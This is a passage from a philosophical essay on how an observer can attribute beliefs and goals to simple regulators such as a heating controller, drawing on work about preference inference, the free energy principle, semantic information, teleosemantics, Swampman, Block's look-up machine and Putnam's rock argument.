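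The observer also has to decide what counts as an input. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that predict readings from actions, models that predict actions from readings, and models that predict both together as the agent and environment interact. Each kind of model has its own smallest version. They also define a restricted model of the environment, which makes predictions only for actions the agent might take. Given any other action, it outputs an error signal and enters a state it never leaves.

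Applied to the heating controller, these definitions give the following numbers of states.

| What the model must predict | States needed |
|---|---|
| Readings after any sequence of actions | 4 |
| The controller's next action, given its latest reading | 1 |
| Actions and readings together, in the regulating cycle | 2 |
| Readings in the cycle, with an error signal for actions the controller wouldn't take | 3 |
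| Readings in the cycle, with any answer allowed for actions it wouldn't take | 1 |

The difference can be much larger. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, an environment contains a hidden bit. The agent can either reset it at random or leave it alone, and either way the agent gets a noisy reading of it. An agent that kept leaving the bit alone would keep accumulating evidence about it, so a model that covers every sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. But this agent always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice, so a model that covers only what it does needs six states, including the one for errors.

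*Causal blankets* (2020) cautions that causal states are guaranteed to show what would have happened under other circumstances only if we can observe the whole system. Suppose that whenever the heating comes on, somebody out of sight also lights a fire. A model could predict the readings perfectly and still be quite wrong about what the heating would do by itself.

Once an observer has made all these choices, there is one smallest predictive model, and she can be wrong about what it is, just as she can be wrong about a train's speed once she has chosen a reference frame. But this model is the most compact way to predict the room, and the controller may not predict the room that way, or at all. The controller has two states, so it cannot keep track of four temperatures. We still need a belief map to say what it believes about them.

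### Simplifying beliefs, goals and rationality together

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why it doesn't work to look for the simplest account of everything the controller does, including its goals. The paper is about whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people often act irrationally.

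Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation (p, R) fits the person's policy π whenever p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so she has nothing more to learn from watching.

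Many explanations fit any policy. For the heating controller, they include these:

| What it wants | How it turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| A comfortable room | Sensibly, given that it remembers only one reading |
| Nothing | It heats after "low" and cools after "high" whatever it wants |
| To heat after "low" and cool after "high" | It does what it most wants at that moment |
| Not to heat after "low" or cool after "high" | It does what it least wants at that moment |
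| An uncomfortable room | It acts as a sensible controller with the opposite goal would |

The explanation in the first row is the one we would normally give. Armstrong and Mindermann call the kinds of explanation in the next three rows degenerate, and they prove that these are always among the simplest. They measure an explanation's complexity, K, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. From any explanation that fits, a short program can work out the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short program can turn the policy into a degenerate explanation, for instance by giving a reward for doing exactly what the policy does. Therefore

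K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + c,

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. A sensible explanation can never be much simpler than the degenerate ones. The explanation in the last row comes from the sensible one by reversing both the goal and the planner, which takes only a few more instructions. So simplicity can't even tell us whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

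Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that for humans the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to state the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their own minds. Any explanation would therefore contain information about whoever gave it, as well as about the behaviour.

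I find this part less convincing. The shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do might work by combining goals with a way of pursuing them. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as any degenerate one, but we still couldn't identify the person's real goals by choosing the shortest explanation.

Observers can usually learn more about an agent's goals by watching it in different environments. That may not help here, because if the planner is unknown, any goal could produce any behaviour. Later work mostly avoids this difficulty by assuming that the observer knows roughly how the agent plans. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which the observer has to learn the goals and the planner together, with research that takes the planner as given. When the planner is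 known, combining several environments reduces the ambiguity, but a wrong assumption about the planner can cause large errors. Even a correct assumption leaves some ambiguity. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that unlimited data from nearly optimal agents is generally not enough to recover their rewards completely. Its learner puts the other player in different situations and tries to learn only as much about that player's rewards as matters for the game.

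The same reasoning applies to beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the shortcomings that a planner has to include, but we can separate them out and explain behaviour by a belief, a goal and a planner. We could say that after a low reading the controller believes the room is cold, wants it comfortable, and acts accordingly. With only one extra instruction, we could instead say that it believes the room is warm, wants it comfortable, and always acts on the opposite of what it believes. If the planner ignored beliefs altogether, we could attribute any belief to the controller, and the shortest account would use something like the one-state world. Minimising the whole account therefore does not rule out trivial beliefs.

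*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) accepts that behaviour may not fully determine an agent's model of the world. It asks which actions the agent might take in new circumstances, given all the models that remain possible. This does not tell us what the agent believes, but it is sensible for someone who has to deal with the agent, since it may not matter which model is the agent's own if they all lead to acceptable actions.

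Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which say what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Observation and simplicity alone can't explain this agreement, so people must share some such assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity and Dennett's rule that we should attribute the beliefs a system ought to have are both examples. Both exclude a controller that always acts against its own beliefs.

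A conventionalist can say she expected this, because the observers' shared assumptions determine which interpretation they choose. An interpretivist can reply that anyone who drops these assumptions is no longer talking about beliefs, because part of what we mean by a belief is that people generally act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs are compatible with both views. They concern what an observer can infer from a policy, so they also leave open what she could learn by looking inside the agent.

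### Simple in which language?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a suitably odd language, the sensible explanation of a person could be the single character "0" and every other explanation could be extremely long. An explanation's lengths in any two languages can differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but there is no limit on how long a translator can be. This matters most for a system as simple as the heating controller, because all the explanations of its behaviour are short, so a change of language could easily reverse their order by length.

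The philosopher David Lewis dealt with a similar problem in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He observed that we can make any theory look simple by inventing a word. If "F" applies to everything when the theory is true and to nothing when it is false, we can state the whole theory as "everything is F". Lewis's answer was that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property, such as having a certain mass, resemble each other in a way that things sharing an unnatural property may not. A standard example of an unnatural property is Nelson Goodman's "grue", which on one version applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Lewis thought we should compare theories for simplicity only in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties.

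Lewis used the same idea to explain what makes one interpretation of a person correct. Someone who looks after her health may seem to want a long life, but her behaviour might equally fit a desire for a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis held that, other things being equal, the correct interpretation attributes beliefs and desires about more natural properties. He thought this was part of what makes her desire a desire for a long life, not a rule of thumb for guessing what she wants.

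Shalizi and Crutchfield want something similar from a description of a pattern. They quote Plato's advice to divide things at the joints, and contrast it with Borges's imaginary encyclopedia, whose classes of animals include those that belong to the Emperor and those that have just broken a flower vase. They object that we learn nothing about animals from these classes. In their own theory, the joints are where our predictions change, but they can find these only after somebody has chosen what to measure. Lewis's natural properties are supposed to exist before that choice, so they could give us a reason to measure one thing rather than another.

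Naturalness would help exclude some bad interpretations of the heating controller, such as one on which it believes that the room is cold on weekdays and that a tank is low at weekends. It gives no reason to prefer temperature to water level, since both seem natural enough, or "exactly 1" to "0 or 1". It also does not exclude an interpretation on which the controller wants the room to be comfortable but acts on the opposite of its beliefs. Lewis did not expect naturalness to be sufficient, since he also thought a correct interpretation should make the person reasonably rational.

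It is also hard to say how natural most of the things we think about are. Lewis looked to physics for the perfectly natural properties, and a definition of "comfortable" or "rain" in terms of mass and charge would be extremely long. A conventionalist who added that naturalness is itself a convention would have to say the same about green and grue, and so hold that only convention makes it better to expect the next emerald to be green. That is a much bigger claim than her original one about regulators.

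### Measuring how intertwined an agent is with its world

Virgo and colleagues suggest another way to rank interpretations, by giving the observer's choices a numerical score, but they don't propose a particular score. An obvious candidate is how intertwined the agent is with its environment, which they use to distinguish the detective from the doorstop.

Such a measure needs a zero point. In their paper on the internal model principle, Baltieri and colleagues call a model trivial if the whole system splits into the model and a remainder, and neither affects how the other changes state. We then learn nothing about the remainder from knowing the model's state. The doorstop is trivial by this definition because only the remainder changes.

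To measure how far a system is from this zero, we could use mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing the agent's state reduces our uncertainty about the environment's state. It requires probabilities, which Virgo and colleagues' theorem does not supply. Suppose we treat all the joint states in a regulating set as equally likely. The heating controller then gets these scores:

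| Joint states in the set | Belief in h | Belief in c | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (h, 1), (c, 2) | exactly 1 | exactly 2 | 1 bit |
| The five that are safe if 0, 1 and 2 are acceptable | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0.17 bits |
| All eight | anything | anything | 0 bits |

This score is zero for total uncertainty and higher for sharper beliefs, but that ranking comes entirely from treating the states as equally likely. If we weight them by how often they occur in the long run, every set gets 1 bit, because only (h, 1) and (c, 2) keep occurring. The score then describes the controller but doesn't distinguish between its 25 belief maps.

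Mutual information also can't distinguish interaction from coincidence. The clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton share a lot of information without affecting each other. A measure of intertwinedness would have to include what happens when we interfere. For example, we could replace the agent's sensor readings and see whether it still succeeds. If the detective received the witness statements from a different case, she would probably charge the wrong person. The doorstop has only one possible reading, so there is nothing to replace it with.

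For the heating controller, the result depends on what we replace the readings with. If we toss a coin for each reading, the controller heats and cools at random, and in the long run the room is at 1 or 2 only half the time. If we play back a recording that alternates between "high" and "low", and start the controller in h with the room at 1, it keeps the room comfortable for ever, so by this test it doesn't need its sensor.

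It needs the sensor only when something disturbs the room. If we use the same recording but start the room at 0, the temperature alternates between 0 and 1, and the room is too cold half the time. With a working sensor, the room would be comfortable after one step and stay that way. To measure intertwinedness, we therefore have to specify which disturbances count and how likely they are, just as the choice between the one-state and four-state worlds depended on which situations the model had to cover. An observer could pick the disturbances that the controller was built to withstand, but to identify them she would have to look at where the controller came from and what it was for.

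## Letting the environment, self-maintenance or history fix the interpretation

The facts that settle what a regulator believes may lie outside its present dynamics, just as the spy's key was not in her ciphertext. They might be facts about the environment it actually works in, what it needs to keep existing, or how it came to be built the way it is.

### Reading beliefs off the actual environment

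The free energy principle is a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, first for the brain and later for self-organising systems in general. Its name comes from variational free energy, a quantity that statisticians minimise when exact Bayesian inference is too hard. The framework includes a method for working out what a system believes.

The recipe starts with a system and surroundings that have settled into a steady state, in which each joint state has a fixed probability. The theorist sorts the variables into internal states, external states and the states in between, such as those of the sense organs. The states in between form a Markov blanket if, once we know them, the internal states tell us nothing more about the external ones:

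p(external, internal | blanket) = p(external | blanket) × p(internal | blanket).

Suppose a pond snail's skin is its blanket. In the long run, when the skin is at b degrees, the water averages b + 2 degrees and the level of some chemical in the snail's nerves averages 3b. An average chemical level of 30 then corresponds to a skin temperature of 10 degrees and an average water temperature of 12. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) calls the function from the average chemical level to the average water temperature a synchronisation map. The snail's full belief about the water temperature is a bell curve centred on 12, and the steady state also fixes its width. No such function exists if two skin temperatures correspond to the same average chemical level but different average water temperatures.

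McGregor and colleagues observe that work on the principle tends to seek a single, privileged belief state related to the system's actual or typical environment. The principle concerns noisy systems in continuous time, so it doesn't strictly cover the heating controller, but we can borrow its method. In the long run the controller and room spend half their time in (h, 1) and half in (c, 2), so state h means "exactly 1" and state c means "exactly 2".

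On this approach, the beliefs are about the room and not a water tank, because the controller is in a room, and only one of the 25 belief maps remains. The occupants can no longer change what the controller believes by buying warmer clothes, because nobody has to specify a good set. The goal also comes from the steady state. According to *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a system's active states return it to its steady state after a disturbance, and this defines the states it prefers. Virgo and colleagues note that the synchronisation map resembles their belief map, with a steady state in place of a forward-closed set, but they don't know whether there is an exact relationship.

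The drawback is that the system can no longer be wrong about how its world works. Suppose a plumber disconnects the controller from the room and wires it to a water tank. Once the tank has settled, the recipe gives the controller true beliefs about water, even though we might want to say that it still thinks it is heating a room. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor avoid this result because their consistency condition leaves out the real environment.

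The snail can still be wrong on a particular day, if the water is at 15 degrees when it would usually be at 12. But it can't be wrong about how water temperature and skin temperature usually go together, because the recipe copies that relationship from the world. People are often wrong about such relationships. A gambler may believe for forty years that a run of reds makes black more likely, even though the roulette wheel's odds have stayed the same the whole time.

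Goals have the same problem if they are defined as the states a system usually occupies. If the heater broke and the weather held the room at 0, then 0 would become the controller's preferred temperature. Similarly, a man who has spent twenty years failing to give up smoking would count as preferring to smoke.

### Whose boundary is it?

The recipe also needs a boundary before it can start. Markov blankets come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on networks of variables. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat may cause movement in a house. Movement or a power surge may set off the alarm, and if it rings, a neighbour called Gloria may phone the owner. The blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Once we know about all four, we learn nothing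 more from Gloria's call about whether anything moved. These four form a blanket in the network that the modeller drew, not a physical boundary around the movement.

Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets of this kind "Pearl blankets". They reserve "Friston blankets" for a newer use, in which the blanket is supposed to be the physical boundary between an agent and its environment. *Multiscale integration*, for example, identifies a cell's Markov blanket with its outer membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that researchers slide from one use to the other. A scientist who makes inferences *with* a model can put the blanket wherever it helps. But she needs further philosophical premises, beyond the success of the mathematics, to claim that the organism itself makes inferences *within* a model and that the blanket really divides it from the world.

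Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, argues that equations alone don't determine what they describe. In 1910 Alfred Lotka wrote down equations for a chemical reaction that speeds itself up. In the 1920s Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish flourished in the Adriatic when the First World War stopped most of the fishing. Andrews thinks the free energy principle is a mathematical structure like these equations, so it is a mistake to ask whether it is true. Andrews also warns against reification, which is mistaking a part of the structure for a part of nature.

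Supporters of the principle have several replies. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, argues that Friston blankets are Markov blankets in a different mathematical setting. Similarly, 1 is the same number among the whole numbers, where its nearest neighbours are 0 and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers are closer. This is a fair reply to the complaint that Friston blankets are a new mathematical invention, but it doesn't show that whatever satisfies the definition is the edge of an agent.

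His other reply is that the principle belongs to physics and is compatible with instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are useful fictions. Theorists build models of an organism's boundary and test them against evidence, and they model the organism *as if* it were inferring the causes of its sensations. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) adds that the charge of confusing map and territory applies to scientific modelling in general. These replies may well save the principle as science, but accepting them means giving up on using it to replace the observer. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020), which also defends the principle, had already described a blanket as something we use to "stipulatively individuate" a system.

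*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts the danger Bruineberg and colleagues describe but prefers a continuum to a sharp division between the two readings. That seems sensible, since some modelled boundaries fit the evidence much better than others. A cell's membrane, for example, affects what gets in and out. But the continuum alone doesn't determine where a particular regulator lies on it.

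If Markov blankets are rare enough in nature, a search for them would find the agents. The evidence on how rare they are is mixed. *On Bayesian mechanics* argues that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets. It cites results showing that, for a very general kind of system, the chance of finding a blanket approaches certainty as the system gets larger. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) uses two standard models to question whether blankets arise so easily in systems away from equilibrium, such as living things.

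Neither answer would help much here. If blankets are everywhere, having one doesn't distinguish a brain from a body, or either from a clothed body. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* accepts this result and describes organisms as blankets within blankets, whose boundaries are "essentially relative and variable". If blankets are rare, some agents may not have one. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) concludes more modestly that a blanket does no more than indicate one possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts. It doesn't indicate which part is the agent. From the heating controller's steady state, we can attribute beliefs about the controller to the room as readily as beliefs about the room to the controller.

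### Staying in existence as the goal

Enactivists hold that an organism's need to maintain itself is what gives things meaning for it. They would start instead from the fact that a bacterium that stops maintaining itself soon ceases to exist. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might make this idea precise by letting the good set contain all the states in which the system still exists.

On this proposal, the goal no longer depends on what the observer wants or on what usually happens. A starving animal is failing at its goal even if it has been starving for months. But nothing that happens in the room can harm the heating controller, so every temperature is acceptable and all 25 belief maps are available again.

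Suppose instead that frost destroys the controller, so it survives only while the room is at 1, 2 or 3. The joint state (c, 1) is now fatal, because the controller cools the room to 0. The controller survives forever from any other joint state with a temperature of 1, 2 or 3. The largest regulating set therefore gives it the belief "1, 2 or 3" in h and "2 or 3" in c. It now has definite beliefs because it can be destroyed. Survival fixes the goal but not yet the interpretation, since an observer could still pick a smaller regulating set and get sharper beliefs.

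### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, also propose using survival to fix the interpretation. They distinguish syntactic information, which is any correlation between a system and its environment, from semantic information, which is the part of that correlation the system needs in order to keep existing.

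To measure the value of the information a system has about its environment, we let many copies of the system run in their own environments for a set time and record their viability, or how well they last. Then we run them again after shuffling the copies among the environments at the start, which destroys the correlations between each copy and its environment but changes nothing else. The value of the information is the drop in viability. If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the next year. Moving hurricanes from one patch of warm ocean to another has little effect on them over the next hour. But if we move birds that have hidden food for the winter to one another's forests, many will starve.

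A partial shuffle shows which information matters. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, food is equally likely to be at any of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is and walks towards it. It eats as soon as it is within one place of the food and dies if it goes too long without eating.

| What the agent's target depends on | Information kept | Chance of missing the food |
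|---|---|---|
| The exact place | 2.32 bits | 0 |
| Whether the food is at 1, at 5 or somewhere between | 1.37 bits | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 24% |

If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can reach it from where it stands, so it doesn't matter which of these positions the agent has in mind. With a random target, the agent goes hungry only when the food is at one end (two times in five) and the agent's target is not on that side (three times in five). The agent needs at least 1.37 bits of information to stay as safe as before, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the remaining 0.95 bits meaningless.

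They then read the content of each internal state off the partial shuffle. When the agent's target is place 2, its state means that the food is at 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability. The good regulator theorem would also have permitted sharper or vaguer beliefs, but this method gives a reason, based on the agent's own needs, to prefer this one. A second version of the measure leaves the starting point unchanged and scrambles the information the system picks up from its environment over time. This is close to replacing the controller's sensor readings and checking whether that affects the system's survival.

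The method doesn't always give one answer. If the agent knows about two sources of food but has time to reach only one, knowing about either one is enough. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that several partial shuffles may then be equally good, and each gives the agent's states a different content.

This approach also needs a time scale. The agent takes several steps to starve, so an observer who counted survivors sooner would find no deaths in either group and conclude that nothing the agent knew had any meaning. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend some period between about a tenth of a second, the fastest reaction time, and a hundred years. A pedestrian's knowledge that a car is coming matters within seconds, while a farmer's knowledge of when to sow matters only after months. An observer could report the result for every time scale instead of picking one, but each state would then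 have a series of contents.

It is harder to choose what counts as the system's continued existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by negative entropy, so a system does well if its state stays within a narrow range. They chose this partly because living things occupy a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of their atoms. But they note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so this measure might count a woman who turned into a rhinoceros as having maintained herself very well. A bird frozen solid has lower entropy than a live one. We could use the probability of staying alive instead, but then we would have to define which states count as alive, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call an incredibly challenging problem even for the bacterium *E. coli*.

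They acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function and, in general, the boundary, the time scale and the starting probabilities. But they argue that a viability function, unlike a list of goals, applies to anything from a rock to a galaxy, and that an agent must keep existing for a while to achieve almost any goal. They also suggest choosing the other three to maximise semantic information, which might identify agents automatically. This would replace several choices with one rule, but there is more than one quantity to maximise, and they leave open which is best.

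Even after every choice is made, a criterion based on survival leaves out too many beliefs. If the clues were shuffled, the detective would do her job badly but live just as long. By this criterion, her suspicion of the cook would have no semantic content, although it is a much clearer case of a belief than anything in a bacterium.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account of error is also doubtful. They say that a system misrepresents the world when its information lowers its viability, as when a mutant bacterium senses where the food is and swims the other way. But the mutant seems to have the right information and to use it badly. Information can be true and still shorten a life, as when a climber knows exactly where his friend is trapped and dies trying to reach him.

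### What a state was selected for

A stopped heart shows how to keep error separate from harm. A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts, by pumping blood, helped animals survive and have offspring with hearts. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping blood, so we can say that it has failed. Ruth Millikan applied this idea to representations in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, an inner state represents whatever had to be the case for the mechanisms that use it to do what natural selection favoured them for doing.

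Fred Dretske gave learning a similar role in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose something in a rat's brain becomes active whenever a light is on, and the rat gets food if it presses a bar while the light is on. At first the activity merely indicates the light. As the rat learns, the activity comes to control the rat's pressing, and it does so *because* it indicates the light. From then on the activity has the function of indicating the light, and it can fail to do so. If a drug triggers it in the dark, the rat wrongly takes the light to be on.

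The standard example of selection is a frog that snaps at small dark spots in its visual field. On the account Kolchinsky and Wolpert summarise, the response evolved because such spots correlated with flies, so the spot carries information about flies. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog and the frog snaps, it has made a mistake. Suppose the experimenter keeps the frog for years in a tank where every moving speck is a pellet, and feeds it by tube. An interpretation based on the steady state of frog and tank would attribute accurate beliefs about pellets to the frog, while on the historical account it is still looking for flies and is wrong every time.

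History therefore settles the agent's goal and the kind of world its beliefs are about, while allowing the goal to go unmet and the beliefs to be false. It also determines which of two coupled systems is the agent, at least when only one of them has been selected for regulating the other. In the case of a frog and its pond, the agent is the frog, because its eyes evolved to guide its tongue and the pond has no history of selection.

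The detective's ancestors never met the cook, so selection can't have favoured her particular suspicions about the cook. Millikan answers that a mechanism's general job can give new states jobs of their own. Honeybees dance to show one another where nectar is, and the angle and length of the dance vary with the nectar's direction and distance. Even when no bee has performed a particular dance before, the rules that selection favoured determine where it should send the others. Similarly, the detective's capacity for reasoning could give content to her new suspicions, though its rules would have to be far more complicated.

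Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not use an account of this kind, because it applies only to things with a history of selection and because they want meaning to depend on what a system does now, whatever its origin. The first objection matters less if other kinds of history can count too. For example, an engineer who built the heating controller to keep a room comfortable may have meant h to signal "0 or 1". Her intention would determine the good set, exclude the water tank and select one belief map.

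Designers are less help than this suggests. The engineer may never have asked herself whether h should mean "0 or 1" or "exactly 1". If a plumber buys the controller and installs it in a tank, his intentions may conflict with hers, and people could reasonably disagree about whose intentions count. An intention is also about something, so the regress of observers threatens again. Millikan would stop it by applying the historical account to the engineer as well. For Virgo and colleagues, the good set that a biologist attributes to an organism can be a fiction that stands in for knowledge, or a hypothesis, about its evolution. Millikan thinks the evolutionary facts fix the interpretation without the fiction.

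### Swampman

The best-known objection to historical accounts comes from a story in Donald Davidson's "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy. But it has no ancestors, designer or past learning, so if content comes from history, it has no beliefs.

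Davidson accepted something close to this. He said that Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, because it had never met them, and couldn't mean what he did by the word "house". But Swampman's dynamics are the same as Davidson's, so every belief map that is consistent for one is consistent for the other, and an interpreter would predict both equally well. So Swampman has beliefs on Dennett's account, at least if predictive success is the test. Many people agree that it has beliefs, and conclude that having them can't depend on history.

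Millikan replies that she is explaining what beliefs are in the actual world, as chemists explain what water is. An imaginary creature that only resembles a believer need not be one, just as a liquid that only looked and tasted like water would not be water. A follower of Dretske can add that Swampman would start learning almost immediately, so he would soon have beliefs.

The reply from chemistry is not entirely convincing, because we understand much better what it would be for something to think than what it would be for something to be water. It is hard to accept that a man who screams and runs from a fire has no idea that it is hot. Still, the story doesn't support conventionalism. Either something about Swampman's present state gives him beliefs or his lack of a past explains why he has none, and neither explanation depends on what an observer chooses to say about him.

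### What the frog's eye is for

The frog raises a problem that is more useful to a conventionalist. Every fly the frog's ancestors caught was also a small, dark, moving thing and a piece of food. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection therefore can't favour a detector of flies over a detector of small, dark, moving things, since the same frogs survive whichever we call it. The choice matters because the historical account was supposed to explain mistakes. If the frog is detecting small, dark, moving things, it makes no mistake when it snaps at a lead pellet, since the pellet is one of them.

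Millikan answers by looking at how the frog uses the signal. The tongue and stomach helped the frog only when the thing in front of it was edible, so the signal means something like "frog food". The philosopher Karen Neander looks instead at what sets the signal off. Selection favoured frogs' eyes because they helped frogs to eat by responding to small, dark, moving things. She concludes that the signal means "small, dark, moving thing", so the frog sees the pellet correctly even though the pellet isn't food.

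Each answer relies on a causal difference, not on an observer's taste. The size and movement of flies triggered the frog's eye, while their nutrients fed the frog, so these properties played different roles in selection. But they are all part of the same history, so we still need a reason to let one of them fix the content. Dennett thinks there may be no such reason in a case this simple, and that we can choose either answer.

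If he is right, we have little freedom in choosing an interpretation. No history of frogs makes the signal mean "water tank" or "stock market". All the candidates concern something in front of the frog and differ only in how they describe it. Yet the choice of description decides whether the frog has a false belief, which is a lot to leave to an observer's preference. Millikan's and Neander's answers both depend on which parts of the frog produce the signal, which parts use it and what each responds to. A record of which frogs survived doesn't include this information, so we would have to look inside the frog.

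## Requiring beliefs to be found in the mechanism

Looking inside a system might show whether it has beliefs at all, as well as settle what a frog's signal is about. Perhaps two systems could behave identically in every situation even though only one thinks about what it is doing. If so, belief depends on internal organisation, and proving that a system keeps something within bounds isn't enough to establish that it has beliefs.

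### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known argument of this kind is in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It concerns intelligence, by which Block means having thought or reason at all. Block imagines a judge who types remarks to an unseen partner for an hour. People can type only finitely many different conversations in that time, so a large team could in principle list a sensible reply to everything the judge might say. To keep the replies convincing, the team writes what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

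The programmers store the replies as a tree. They write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge might say next, and so on until the hour is up. When the judge types something, the machine follows the matching branch and prints the reply stored there. It responds sensibly whatever she says, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability.

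Block doesn't require thinkers to work the way we do. If Martians behaved like us but processed information differently, he would still call them intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour don't involve intelligence. He says the look-up machine lacks a "richness" of processing, though he admits he can't say much about what this richness is.

Nobody could build the machine, but it still refutes the view that thought consists in behaving sensibly, because a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what thought is. If the judge had just ten possible remarks at each of a hundred turns, the tree would need 10¹⁰⁰ branches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to treat sensible conversation as strong evidence of thought, since anything that really conversed this well would have to work in some other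 way.

The consistency condition in the good regulator theorem can't distinguish the look-up machine from Aunt Bertha. Suppose she is a deterministic machine of the kind the theorem covers, and we have a consistent belief map for her. The look-up machine's state is its place in the tree, which records everything the judge has typed so far. We can attribute to each place the beliefs that the map gives Bertha after the same remarks. The two always give the same replies, so the machine's attributed beliefs update consistently too. (When the hour ends and the machine stops, we can call it totally uncertain, which is always consistent.) This interpretation isn't trivial like the doorstop's, because the attributed beliefs change as Bertha's do.

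### How to run a program on a rock

If the look-up machine has the wrong kind of inner process, it is natural to suggest that believers must run the right kind of program. But then we need to know what it takes for a physical object to run one program rather than another. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that, by an apparently reasonable standard, every ordinary object runs every program of a certain kind. Chalmers sets out this argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

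A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam's example has no inputs and alternates between two states. The heating controller does the same while it keeps the room comfortable, so we can call the states h and c.

Putnam argues that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting it. We can therefore give a different name, from s₁ to s₇, to the range of states it passes through in each minute between 12:00 and 12:07. We then define h as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and c as "s₂, s₄ or s₆".

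| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Automaton | h | c | h | c | h | c | h |
| Attributed temperature | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The rock now goes through the controller's states in the right order. If we add the controller's belief map, as in the last row, the rock also "believes" that the room is at 1, then at 2, and so on. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

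Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He suggested that under the right interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. He inferred that computation isn't intrinsic to physics and that observers assign it to things. If he is right, any program we find inside a regulator also depends on an observer.

Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. To really run it, the rock would have to move from h to c however it came to be in h. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state that isn't on our list. An automaton may also have states that don't come up on a particular run, and the rock would need states that behave correspondingly.

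Chalmers shows that a fairly simple object can meet both requirements. It needs a clock, a part that goes reliably through a series of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock provides a dependable sequence, and the other dial positions provide sequences for the states that didn't come up. Any object with these two parts runs every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. A wind-up toy might go through the same series of states as a person, but it wouldn't respond differently if different things happened to it.

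Inputs make the task harder. A controller in state h has to move to c after a high reading and stay in h after a low one, while the rock's next state doesn't depend on the reading. But if a device records every input, each sequence of inputs puts it in a different state, and we can label that state with whatever state the automaton would have reached. Chalmers gives the example of a device that always outputs zero. With a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as running a program that works out whether each number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. The same method gave the look-up machine Aunt Bertha's beliefs.

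Chalmers therefore describes automata whose states have several components, and adds the requirement that each component correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must affect one another as the program specifies, including in combinations of states that never occur. A system could fake this by keeping records only if every region recorded the previous state of every other region. With three regions, the records would triple in size at each step, so after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large.

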